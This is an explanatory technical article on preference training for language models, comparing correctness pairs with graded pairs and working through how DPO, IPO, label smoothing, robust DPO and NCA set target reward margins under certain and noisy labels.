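# Correct-or-incorrect and graded preference pairs: how the kind of difference bears on the choice of training loss

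## What preference pairs record and what the word margin means

In preference training, developers adjust a language model with pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A language model assigns probabilities token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Preference training compares these sums for the two answers.

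The label on a preference pair may come from an answer key, a paid annotator or another language model, and it does not always record the same kind of difference. The two pairs below are invented examples.

| | Arithmetic problem | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A baker packs 84 rolls into bags of 6 and sells every bag for 4 euros. How much money does she take? | Summarise: "The town library will close from 3 to 17 March while builders replace the roof. Readers can return books at the town hall, and the library will charge no late fees for those two weeks." |
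| Chosen | 84 ÷ 6 = 14 bags. 14 × 4 = 56. She takes 56 euros. | The library closes from 3 to 17 March for a new roof; return books at the town hall, with no late fees. |
| Rejected | 84 ÷ 6 = 16 bags. 16 × 4 = 64. She takes 64 euros. | The library will close for two weeks in March because of work on the roof. |

The arithmetic pair is a *correctness pair*, in which the chosen answer passes a correctness check and the rejected answer fails it. A *verifier* is a program or model that marks a single answer correct or incorrect, such as a unit test or an answer checker. The summaries form a *graded pair*, in which both answers are acceptable but one is rated better. The shorter summary is accurate but leaves out what a reader with a borrowed book would want to know. The two pairs look alike in a training file because each consists of a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text.

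### The standard loss

The older method of learning from such pairs has two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with one loss function, DPO. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, many well-known open models have since used DPO or a variant, including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

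The derivation rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues then take the usual aim of the reinforcement learning step: maximise the reward, minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of its starting point, the *reference model*. The best possible model for that aim has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives β times the log of a ratio of probabilities, plus a term for the constant. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.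 What remains is computable from the two models alone:

*implicit reward* of an answer = β × log (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

*reward margin* = implicit reward of the chosen answer − implicit reward of the rejected answer

DPO loss for the pair = −log σ(reward margin)

Suppose the reference model gives the baker's right solution a log-probability of −20 and the wrong one −22, and after some training the trained model gives them −18 and −25. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the reward margin is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47 in natural logarithms. Before training starts, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a reward margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

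The constant β sets how much a given change in probability affects the loss. With β = 0.5, the same four log-probabilities would give a reward margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, and the pair would have little further effect on training. A larger β thus keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

The loss depends on how much the log-probability of the right solution changes relative to that of the wrong one, not on whether either rises or falls. If the right solution had fallen from −20 to −21 and the wrong one from −22 to −28, the reward margin would again be 0.5 and the loss again 0.47, although the right solution would have become less likely. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* that the loss permits this drop, usually called likelihood displacement,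 as long as the reward margin keeps growing.

The loss also ignores the size and kind of the difference in quality. If the library summaries had the same four log-probabilities as the baker's solutions, they would produce the same loss and the same push on the reward margin. Lambert describes this as a weakness, since DPO gives every pair equal weight even when annotators have supplied a richer label. The strength of the push varies from pair to pair because the gradient contains the factor β × σ(−reward margin), which in the example has dropped from 0.5β at the start to 0.38β. But that factor depends on how far the model has already separated the two answers, so at the same reward margin it would be the same for a gross error and for a slightly flat summary.

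### Three quantities under one name

Papers on this subject use the word "margin" for at least three different numbers, and a reader who confuses them will misread the results.

| Term | Definition | Origin | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label gap | Quality score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer | Annotators, a judge or a scoring model | Fixed |
| Reward margin | Implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer | The trained and reference models | Changes at every step |
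| Offset | A number subtracted from the reward margin inside the loss | The designer of the training run, often by way of the label gap | Usually fixed |

In the title of *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "margin" to mean the label gap, the difference between the two rating scores. They treat pairs with a small gap as difficult. They also plot "reward margins", meaning the model's own separation of the two answers. Chen and colleagues use "reward margin" in that sense throughout.

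*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tests the offset on a separate reward model, using a loss it calls Margin BT, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. The same subtraction works inside the DPO loss. For the baker's pair, which has a reward margin of 0.5, an offset of 1 raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97, and an offset of 3 raises it to 2.58. To bring the loss back to 0.47, the model would need reward margins of 1.5 and 3.5. The paper also tests multiplying the whole loss by m. It still calls m the margin term, but m is then a weight, and a larger m makes the pair count for more without requiring a particular gap between the rewards.

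None of the three converts directly into another. A label gap is in the units of a rating scale, while a reward margin is a log-ratio of probabilities multiplied by β. Anyone who derives an offset from a label gap has to choose a conversion factor, because it can't be determined from the ratings.

### How developers make the pairs

UltraInteract is a collection of 219,819 correctness pairs, of which roughly 52% are mathematics, 44% code and 4% logic. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built it from about 86,000 problems in 12 existing datasets. They selected problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve, and only from datasets that came with known solutions. A model works through each problem in steps, a Python interpreter runs any code, and the environment marks the solution correct or incorrect. Yuan and colleagues sampled 20 attempts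 and kept a correct one at random. If none was correct, they sampled from stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and if that also failed, they showed the model the reference answer and its rationale. The incorrect attempt in the pair then went into another turn, with criticism from GPT-4, and could yield a further pair, up to a maximum of five turns.

The labels in such a set are reliable because they rest on ground truth, but the two answers in a pair can differ in style and length as well as in correctness. Yuan and colleagues deliberately drew them from different models, and on the hardest problems the model that wrote the chosen answer had seen the solution. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) applies the same method to whole reasoning traces and adds a second kind of correctness pair, in which one attempt to check a proposed answer reaches the right verdict and another reaches the wrong one.

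UltraFeedback, by contrast, provides graded pairs. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues took 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This gives 340,025 pairs, but many users keep far fewer. Chen and colleagues describe the common practice as pairing the best answer with a random one of the other three and discarding the scores. In a version with about 61,000 pairs, Pang and colleagues found that roughly half had a label gap below one point, and 7,387 (about 12%) had a gap below half a point.

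A small gap in these ratings can come from either a graded pair or a correct-or-incorrect one. Cui and colleagues average the four scores to rank answers for one of their own reward models. Suppose one answer scores 5 on every aspect. A rival that contains a factual error, and scores 3 on truthfulness and 5 on the rest, averages 4.5. A rival that is true throughout, but scores 4 on helpfulness and instruction following and 5 on the rest, also averages 4.5. The gap is half a point in both pairs, but only the first involves a factual error.

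In some pairs, it is doubtful that the chosen answer is the better one. *RE-PO* (2025), which estimates the probability that each label is correct, describes one such pair from a dataset derived from UltraFeedback. The prompt asked only for a topic code. The chosen answer began with the correct code but then added a series of unrequested problems and misclassified several of them. The rejected answer also gave the correct code and stayed much closer to the request. The method estimated a probability of about 0.04 that the label was correct.

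Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets rely on human annotators and record how strong each preference is. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators compared each pair and chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest judgments, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw judgments to 0.88 after filtering, so much of the apparent consensus in the published set comes from removing disputed cases. Annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score, so pairwise comparison picked up differences that ratings missed.

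Raters also agree more often when the gap in quality is larger. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of summaries, two raters agreed 65% of the time when the systems were closely matched, and 87% of the time when one system was so weak that it won only 17% of comparisons. A graded label in this sense records the answer most people would probably give, and how far the reward margin should grow on that pair depends on how probable that answer is.

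The larger successor set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 samples labeled on the same strength scale. These include 4,918 on science and technology and 8,857 on code, for which annotators needed relevant degrees or work experience. The code annotators judged general qualities and also whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. A pair of programs can therefore be a graded pair, even though verifiers are easy to find for programming. The strength labels also varied with the firm that hired the annotators. Judgments managed by Scale AI cluster around "better" in either direction, while those managed by Translated, which handled the multilingual part, cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the annotators' training or the easier prompts. Until someone separates those causes, it isn't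 safe to assume that "much better" means the same thing from different vendors.

Some recent preference datasets contain no judgment of individual pairs. Lambert reports that, for the preference data of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. The larger model will usually do better, but only a further check could show whether a given pair contains an error, differs only in polish, or has the better answer marked as rejected.

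### Cases that resist the division

Even with a verifier, some pairs do not fit neatly into either kind, such as those that include a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. A solution to the baker's problem might assume that a third of the rolls go unsold, charge one euro for each of the others, and arrive at 56. A verifier that checks only the final number passes it, so "correct" in a correctness pair always means correct by a particular check. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls such errors one-sided label noise, because flawed solutions enter the correct class while the incorrect class stays clean. Its experiments replaced between 5% and 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones that kept their "correct" label, and its method remained effective. That method trains a model to score reasoning steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

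The reverse case is a wrong answer with one late mistake: 84 ÷ 6 = 14, then 14 × 4 = 54. By the definition it belongs with the rejected answers, even though half of its working is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes reasoning traces with wrong final answers as mixtures of correct and incorrect steps, and argues that the correct ones are useful for training. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so it pushes down the probability of the correct steps along with the mistake, except where both answers open with the same words and the terms for those words cancel.

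Code that passes eight of ten tests is harder to classify. It is the rejected response in a correctness pair if the other program passes all ten. If the other program passes only three, the first is clearly better, but the pair fits neither definition because both programs fail the full check and neither is acceptable in kind. A binary verdict like UltraInteract's would mark both as wrong and give no reason to prefer either. Scoring each program by the share of tests it passes would supply a label gap, but it would also treat a broken program as a good example.

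Some pairs set a harmful answer beside a harmless one. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, has a category of these, in which one answer complies with an unsafe request and the other refuses. The difference is one of kind, as in a correctness pair, because better writing doesn't make instructions for a crime acceptable. But there is no answer key, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. When Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraInteract, UltraFeedback and about 3,000 safety pairs, they added a special term to the loss for the UltraInteract pairs only. For the safety pairs, they used the same plain comparison loss as for the rated pairs from UltraFeedback.

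## How the reward margin behaves under certain and uncertain labels

The DPO loss does not depend on the size or kind of a difference in quality, so correctness pairs and graded pairs can end up with different reward margins only if their labels differ in consistency. Let p be the probability that the chosen answer would win if someone repeated the comparison. For the baker's two solutions, p is 1 or close to it, since any sound check favours 56 euros. For the library summaries, p might be 0.7, because some readers would prefer the shorter one.

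### The margin at which the loss is least

Suppose a training set contains the same comparison many times. One answer wins a proportion p of the time and loses the rest. Write m for its reward margin over the other answer. Each win adds −log σ(m) to the loss and each defeat adds −log σ(−m), so the average is

L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p. While σ(m) is below p the slope is negative and a larger margin lowers the loss; once σ(m) exceeds p, a larger margin raises it. The lowest point lies where σ(m) = p, which gives

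m = log (p / (1 − p))

The expected loss is lowest when the reward margin equals the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first answer beats the second. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for every prompt and pair of answers, and describe it as a standard property of the logistic loss. If p = 1, the term weighted by 1 − p vanishes and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

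Dividing the margin by β gives the distance the model has to move in log-probability.

| p | Reward margin at the minimum | Change in the log-probability gap from the reference model, β = 0.1 | Factor by which the ratio of the two probabilities grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 4,800 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1 million |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3.5 billion |
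| 0.95 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 6 trillion |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

The factors in the last column build up over whole answers. A gap of 29.4 spread over 100 tokens changes the probability ratio at each token by about a third. In the baker's example, the reference model already favours the right solution by 2, so at p = 0.95 the trained model would favour it by 31.4. With β = 0.5, the required changes are a fifth as large, at 1.7 for p = 0.7 and 5.9 for p = 0.95.

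Ranking the answers correctly takes far less than this. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which training has shifted probability towards the preferred answer, relative to the other answer and to the reference model. It depends only on the sign of the margin. For a comparison with p = 0.7, any positive margin gives the maximum accuracy of 70%. When the label is certain, a margin of 0.1 already counts as fully accurate, and any further reduction in the loss comes from widening a margin that already has the right sign.

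### Certain labels and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that certain labels disable the penalty that should keep the model close to the reference model. If one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite difference between their hidden scores. The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Dividing an infinite difference by β leaves it infinite, so the losing answer gets a probability of zero, however large β is. The penalty weakens gradually as preferences approach certainty.

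They also object to the log-odds scale. On that scale, raising a win probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 units, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.84. Training this way therefore rewards a model as much for improving an answer that already wins almost every time as for turning an even contest into a clear win.

In their account, the older two-step method has less of this problem because its separate reward model usually underfits. The reward model's scores stay finite even when infinite scores would fit the labels best, and this also restrains the policy trained on those scores in the reinforcement learning step. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

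Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the point with very small experiments. In one, there are three possible answers and no prompt, and the data are three comparisons in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. The model has three adjustable numbers and was trained for 18,000 steps. DPO moved all the probability to A at every penalty strength they tried, while their proposed alternative loss stayed near the uniform reference model when the penalty was strong. Language models differ in important ways, because their answers share parameters and developers usually stop training after a few passes over the data. The researchers mention early stopping as a standard remedy and leave tests on language models to later work.

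An infinite target for the reward margin may be acceptable for a correctness pair, since nobody wants the model to keep a small chance of writing 84 ÷ 6 = 16 just because the reference model had one. The argument against it is stronger for graded pairs, where the true p is 0.7 or 0.8 and a probability of zero for the losing answer misrepresents what people prefer. For correctness pairs, the worry is that other things in the model may change as the margin grows, because the loss constrains only the difference between the two answers' rewards.

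### The finite target of IPO

The alternative loss, Identity Preference Optimization or IPO, uses the win probability itself in place of its log-odds. Let h be the log-ratio gap, which is the reward margin divided by β. For each pair, the IPO loss is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target for h is 5. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the same loss as the squared difference between the reward margin and one half, which shows that the target margin is 0.5 for any β. This squared loss rises again when the margin exceeds 0.5, so training lowers a margin of 2, whereas DPO would keep raising it.

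For a repeated comparison the average loss is p(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2β))². Setting its slope to zero gives

h = (2p − 1) / (2β)

At β = 0.1, the IPO gap is 2 for p = 0.7, 4.5 for p = 0.95 and 5 for p = 1, while the DPO gaps are 8.5, 29.4 and infinity. The IPO gap for a pair with a certain label is therefore only two and a half times the gap for a pair on which three people in ten disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when the label is certain and the two answers start out equally likely, IPO gives the winner a final probability of σ(1/(2β)). This is 0.993 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1, while DPO takes the probability to 1 in both cases.

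The formula holds when two answers are compared only with each other. With more answers to the same prompt, the IPO target depends on each answer's average win rate against all the others. β also has a different effect in the two losses. For win rates near one half, the target gap at the same β is about four times as large under DPO as under IPO (4.1 against 1 when p = 0.6). An experiment that sets β to 0.1 in both is therefore partly comparing a loose constraint with a tight one.

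### Graded pairs with a single label

The calculation so far assumes that the loss receives p. Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so the observed win rate of the chosen answer is always 1. A graded pair labeled once adds −log σ(m) to the DPO loss, just as a correctness pair does, and no finite value of m minimizes this term.

A few extra labels don't reliably fix this. If the true win rate is 0.8, three independent labels all favour the better answer 51% of the time, and five do so 33% of the time. Collecting several judgments also doesn't help if the developer keeps only the majority verdict. For example, a DPO run that uses only the final order from HelpSteer2-Preference discards the annotators' disagreement.

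The loss can recover the difference between the two kinds of pair if the same comparison appears repeatedly in the data and the dissenting labels are kept. A developer can also use a soft label by putting an estimate of p, perhaps from ratings, into the formula for L(m).

Conflict between related pairs has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 pairs of summaries all differ in the same way, one fuller and one shorter, and the fuller summary wins 700 times. A model that cannot distinguish those 700 pairs from the other 300 must give them all about the same margin, and the best common margin is 0.85 in favor of the fuller summary. So graded data can limit its own margins even with one label per pair, provided the model learns general features. If the model has the capacity and training time to fit every pair separately, the target margin for each pair is infinite again. A set of 1,000 error-free correctness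 pairs has no such conflict, because a wrong answer is never preferred to a right answer to the same problem.

Labels can also conflict among the answers to a single prompt. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each once. The three margins cannot all be positive, because they are differences between scores and must sum to zero. The loss is lowest when all three margins are zero, even though each label looked certain on its own. Wills and colleagues use this fact to define a general measure called triangle-curl, in which the log-odds are summed around three answers, then squared and averaged. It is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the preferences.

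A consistent order doesn't guarantee that a set of scores can match every preference rate. If A beats B with p = 0.7 and B beats C with p = 0.7, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C with p = 0.84. If people actually prefer A to C 95% of the time, no set of scores can match all three rates, and a larger model won't help. The triangle-curl theorems assume that every p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so they don't cover correctness pairs with error-free labels.

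### How the weight of a pair changes during training

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran forever, but in a finite run the size of each update matters more. At the first step, the gradient weight βσ(−m) is 0.5β for the baker's pair, the library summaries and a pair with a label gap of four points. Their updates can still differ, because the weight multiplies the gradient of the answers' log-probabilities, which depends on the texts.

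| Reward margin | σ(−margin) | Share of the initial weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 146% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.3% |

From the second step on, the weight of each pair depends on how easily the model separates the two responses. A pair with an obvious error loses weight early because the model quickly learns to avoid the error, while a pair with a subtle error gains weight if the model still ranks it the wrong way round. A mislabeled pair also gains weight if the rest of the training pushes its margin below zero. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting necessary in practice because their model could degenerate without it.

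Because the weight shrinks as the margin grows, the margin of a certain pair keeps rising towards its infinite target, but more and more slowly. If each step raises the margin in proportion to the pair's current weight, moving from 5 to 6 takes about 94 times as many steps as moving from 0 to 1. The margin at the end of a run therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and β, and a final margin of 6 is weak evidence of how much better the chosen answer was.

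With repeated labels, the average push is β(p − σ(m)), where p is the share of labels favoring the majority response and m is its reward margin over the other response. For p = 0.7, the push starts at 0.2β, because three of every ten labels push the other way, and it reaches zero at a margin of 0.85. For p = 1, it starts at 0.5β. Correct-or-incorrect and graded pairs therefore differ from the first step, provided the training set contains the dissenting labels.

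Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this stage of training after a finite number of steps, whereas most earlier theory assumed convergence. They treat mislabeled pairs and uncertain pairs as separate sources of noise, and their results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the gap between the two responses once it reaches a set size. In their analysis, how much a given noise rate harms performance on new pairs depends on the number of samples and the distribution of the preference data.

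### Verifier error and losses that allow for it

Verifier errors give correctness pairs a finite target margin. If 5% of the pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen, p is 0.95 instead of 1, and the expected loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94. If 1% are reversed, it is lowest at 4.60.

An error rate for single answers must first be converted into one for pairs. Suppose a checker misjudges 5% of all answers, and half of the sampled attempts are right. When a developer pairs an answer that passed with one that failed, both verdicts are correct in 90.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.25%. In the remaining 9.5%, the two answers are equally right or equally wrong. Counting those cases as coin tosses gives p = 0.95 again. The same checker produces less reliable pairs on hard problems. If only one attempt in ten is right, 32% of the answers that pass are wrong, p drops to about 0.84, and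 the target margin falls to 1.63.

This target exists only as an average over the set. Each pair still has one label, and a deterministic checker makes the same mistake every time it runs. A model that can fit each pair individually would also widen the margin on pairs with reversed labels, in favour of the wrong solution. To prevent this, a developer can include the error rate, ε, in the loss.

Label smoothing, or conservative DPO when applied to this loss, treats every label as though it had a probability ε of being reversed:

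loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is L(m) with p = 1 − ε. A pair labeled once now has a target margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.94 for ε = 0.05, and gradient descent reduces any margin above that target.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that looks similar and behaves quite differently:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This version subtracts the second term, the loss of the reversed pair, instead of adding it. If labels flip at rate ε, the errors cancel on average, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. The next table gives the target margins for ε = 0.05. The observed p is the proportion of labels in the data that favour an answer, including erroneous labels.

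| Observed p | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single label) | none | 2.94 | none |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.25 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Smoothing keeps margins finite, whereas robust DPO estimates the margin that error-free labels would have produced, which is infinite for a correctness pair. On an isolated pair, robust DPO increases the margin even more strongly than DPO does, since its gradient levels off at ε/(1 − 2ε) instead of falling to zero. The row for 0.95 also shows that smoothing counts the noise twice when the data already contain it as conflicting labels. Smoothing therefore suits a developer who wants verifier error to limit the margin, while robust DPO suits one who mainly wants to stop bad labels from distorting the preferences the model learns.

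*Provably Robust DPO* reports experiments on the sentiment of film reviews and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. Plain DPO deteriorated under heavy noise, and the robust loss held up better than both plain DPO and the smoothed version. Neither dataset consists of correctness pairs. Label noise multiplies the paper's bound on the model's shortfall by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. This factor is 1.11 for an error rate of 5%, and 5 for 40%.

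Noise rates near the upper end are realistic for graded pairs. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that report noise rates of 20% to 40% in preference data, for both human and machine annotators. It also cites a study in which 10% more noise lowered DPO's win rate by up to 30%. The Bradley-Terry target for the reward margin is 1.39 at 20% noise and 0.41 at 40%.

Both corrections need a value for ε. Developers can estimate a verifier's ε by checking a sample of its labels against known solutions. Human preferences have no comparable standard, and annotators are more likely to reverse a close pair than a clear one, so a single ε describes their errors poorly. *RE-PO* criticises the common assumption that all labels are equally reliable. A uniform ε also gives every pair labeled once the same target, so smoothing distinguishes correctness pairs from graded pairs only if the developer sets a separate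 ε for each type.

### How the making of pairs shifts the target

The probability p depends on how the dataset was built as well as on what people think of the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define p as the number of times A is chosen over B in the data, divided by the number of times the two are compared. They prove that Bradley-Terry training fits these proportions as closely as a model based on scores can, and exactly if some set of scores reproduces them. Such scores exist, for example, when the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently for each prompt. An answer's score is then the log of how often it appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. They warn that the condition can fail badly when someone produces the chosen answers by editing the rejected ones.

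In this work, "margin" means the difference between two target scores, which is the log-odds in the first table above. According to the theory, margin size and connectivity affect how quickly a model learns to rank. Larger margins help because moderate errors in the estimated scores cannot reverse a widely separated pair. Connectivity is how well the comparisons in the training data cover the differences that matter in the test.

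To isolate the effect of margins, Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial data on 16 items with known scores, then made a second version with the same ranking but evenly spaced scores. When there were few comparisons, models trained on the evenly spaced version ranked considerably more accurately, with the largest advantage on pairs whose original scores were closest. The advantage shrank with more comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

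| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of human preferences, has the smallest margins but outperforms the two safety-focused sets, so large margins on the wrong kind of comparison don't help much. UltraFeedback also benefits from being tested on data like its own.

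In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the same three researchers examine a common way of making pairs, in which a model writes N answers and the best becomes the chosen one. In the version easiest to analyse, the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the same model. It can therefore be better than the chosen answer, and these reversals keep the target margin finite. If F₁ and F₂ are the shares of the model's answers that score no higher than answers 1 and 2, the target margin between those two answers is N × log(F₁/F₂) plus a term that stays bounded as N grows.

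When each possible answer is rare, the formula for an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 60th reduces to (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.6).

| N | Target margin | Implied p | Log-probability gap in DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 2.84 | 0.94 | 28.4 |
| 16 | 6.08 | 0.998 | 60.8 |

Every row has the same two texts and the same label gap. When N is large enough, the target for a graded pair reaches the range seen for a correctness pair with few errors, because as N grows, the better answer appears among the chosen ones more often and the weaker one almost never does.

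In practice, developers usually take the rejected answer from the same N candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. If the scoring is consistent, the better answer then wins every time a given pair occurs, and the paper shows that a sufficiently flexible model has no finite optimum. As inputs to the loss, graded pairs ranked by a fixed reward model are therefore as certain as pairs built with an answer key. For models with bounded scores, the result approaches that of the independent version as N grows.

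Larger values of N reduce connectivity, because the training pairs increasingly compare the very best answers with the rest or with the very worst, and comparisons between answers of middling quality become scarce. On artificial data with 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and it led N = 8 by up to 10 points at 131,072 pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger set needed four times as many labels but half as many generated answers. Small N never overtook large N on these prompts, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the whole range of quality evenly.

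Pukdee and colleagues also changed which candidates were available before the selection, with N fixed at 4. Their theory predicts a wider margin between two answers when more of the model's output falls between them in quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each test pair consisted of a correct solution and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Adding more top-scoring candidates to the training pool lowered accuracy, and removing some with middling scores raised it. The correct test solutions had an average score of about 25 and the incorrect ones about 15. The candidates already clustered near the higher average, so adding more top-scoring ones left fewer between the two. These experiments all measure how well a separate reward model ranks answers, and the paper leaves open how far the gains carry over to a language model trained on the same pairs.

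## The case for raising the probability of correct answers directly

A reward margin can grow because the chosen answer becomes more likely or because the rejected answer becomes less likely, and DPO does not specify which. Two 2024 papers argue that the difference matters a great deal for correctness pairs and hardly at all for graded ones. Chen and colleagues proposed a loss called NCA, and Yuan and colleagues presented UltraInteract and Eurus, a family of models trained on it. Both papers favour an absolute term, a part of the loss that acts on the probability of one answer by itself.

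### Why a fall in the chosen answer could do more harm in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues point out that many different replies to a conversational prompt can be valid, and the preference between them is relative, whereas reasoning tasks have far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. When likelihood displacement lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, other answers must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the result as a shift towards responses outside the training data.

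Suppose DPO makes both of the baker's solutions less likely. The model then gives more probability to other texts. If most of these arrive at 52 or 60 euros, the model has become worse at the problem even though its reward margin has improved. If the same thing happens to the library summaries, the probability may go to a third summary that is as good as the chosen one.

Chen and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of the data. In mathematics and coding, the preferred response is often the ground truth, good responses are sparse, and the model should stay close to the one it is given. Datasets for summarising or role-play record relative preferences and contain no ideal answer. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that DPO may suit those tasks better, because it leaves more to the model's ability to generalise.

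The harm from the leak also depends on how often the model already solves the problem. If a model solves the baker's problem nine times in ten, most of its probability is already on correct solutions in various wordings, so probability that leaves one of them may well go to another. On a problem it solves once in fifty attempts, the leaked probability would mostly go to wrong answers. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that are hard for the model being trained, such as those in UltraInteract.

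### The pairwise NCA loss

NCA is based on noise contrastive estimation, a method that trains a model to tell real samples from noise. Chen and colleagues imagine an answer drawn with equal chance from the reference model or from an ideally tuned one, and train the model to guess which. The estimated probability that the answer came from the ideal model is σ(r), where r is the answer's implicit reward. For a preference pair with implicit rewards r(chosen) and r(rejected), the loss is

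−log σ(r(chosen)) − ½ log σ(−r(chosen)) − ½ log σ(−r(rejected))

The first term falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely. The second term, which has half the weight, rises at the same time and partly offsets this decrease. The third term falls as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

The slope of the loss with respect to the chosen reward is ½σ(r) − σ(−r). It is zero when σ(r) is twice σ(−r), so e^r = 2 and r = ln 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, this is a rise of 6.9 in log-probability, which makes the chosen answer 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. The log-probability of the baker's right solution would rise from −20 to about −13.1. The slope with respect to the rejected reward is ½σ(r), which is always positive. Lowering the rejected reward therefore always reduces the loss, and the reward falls without limit.

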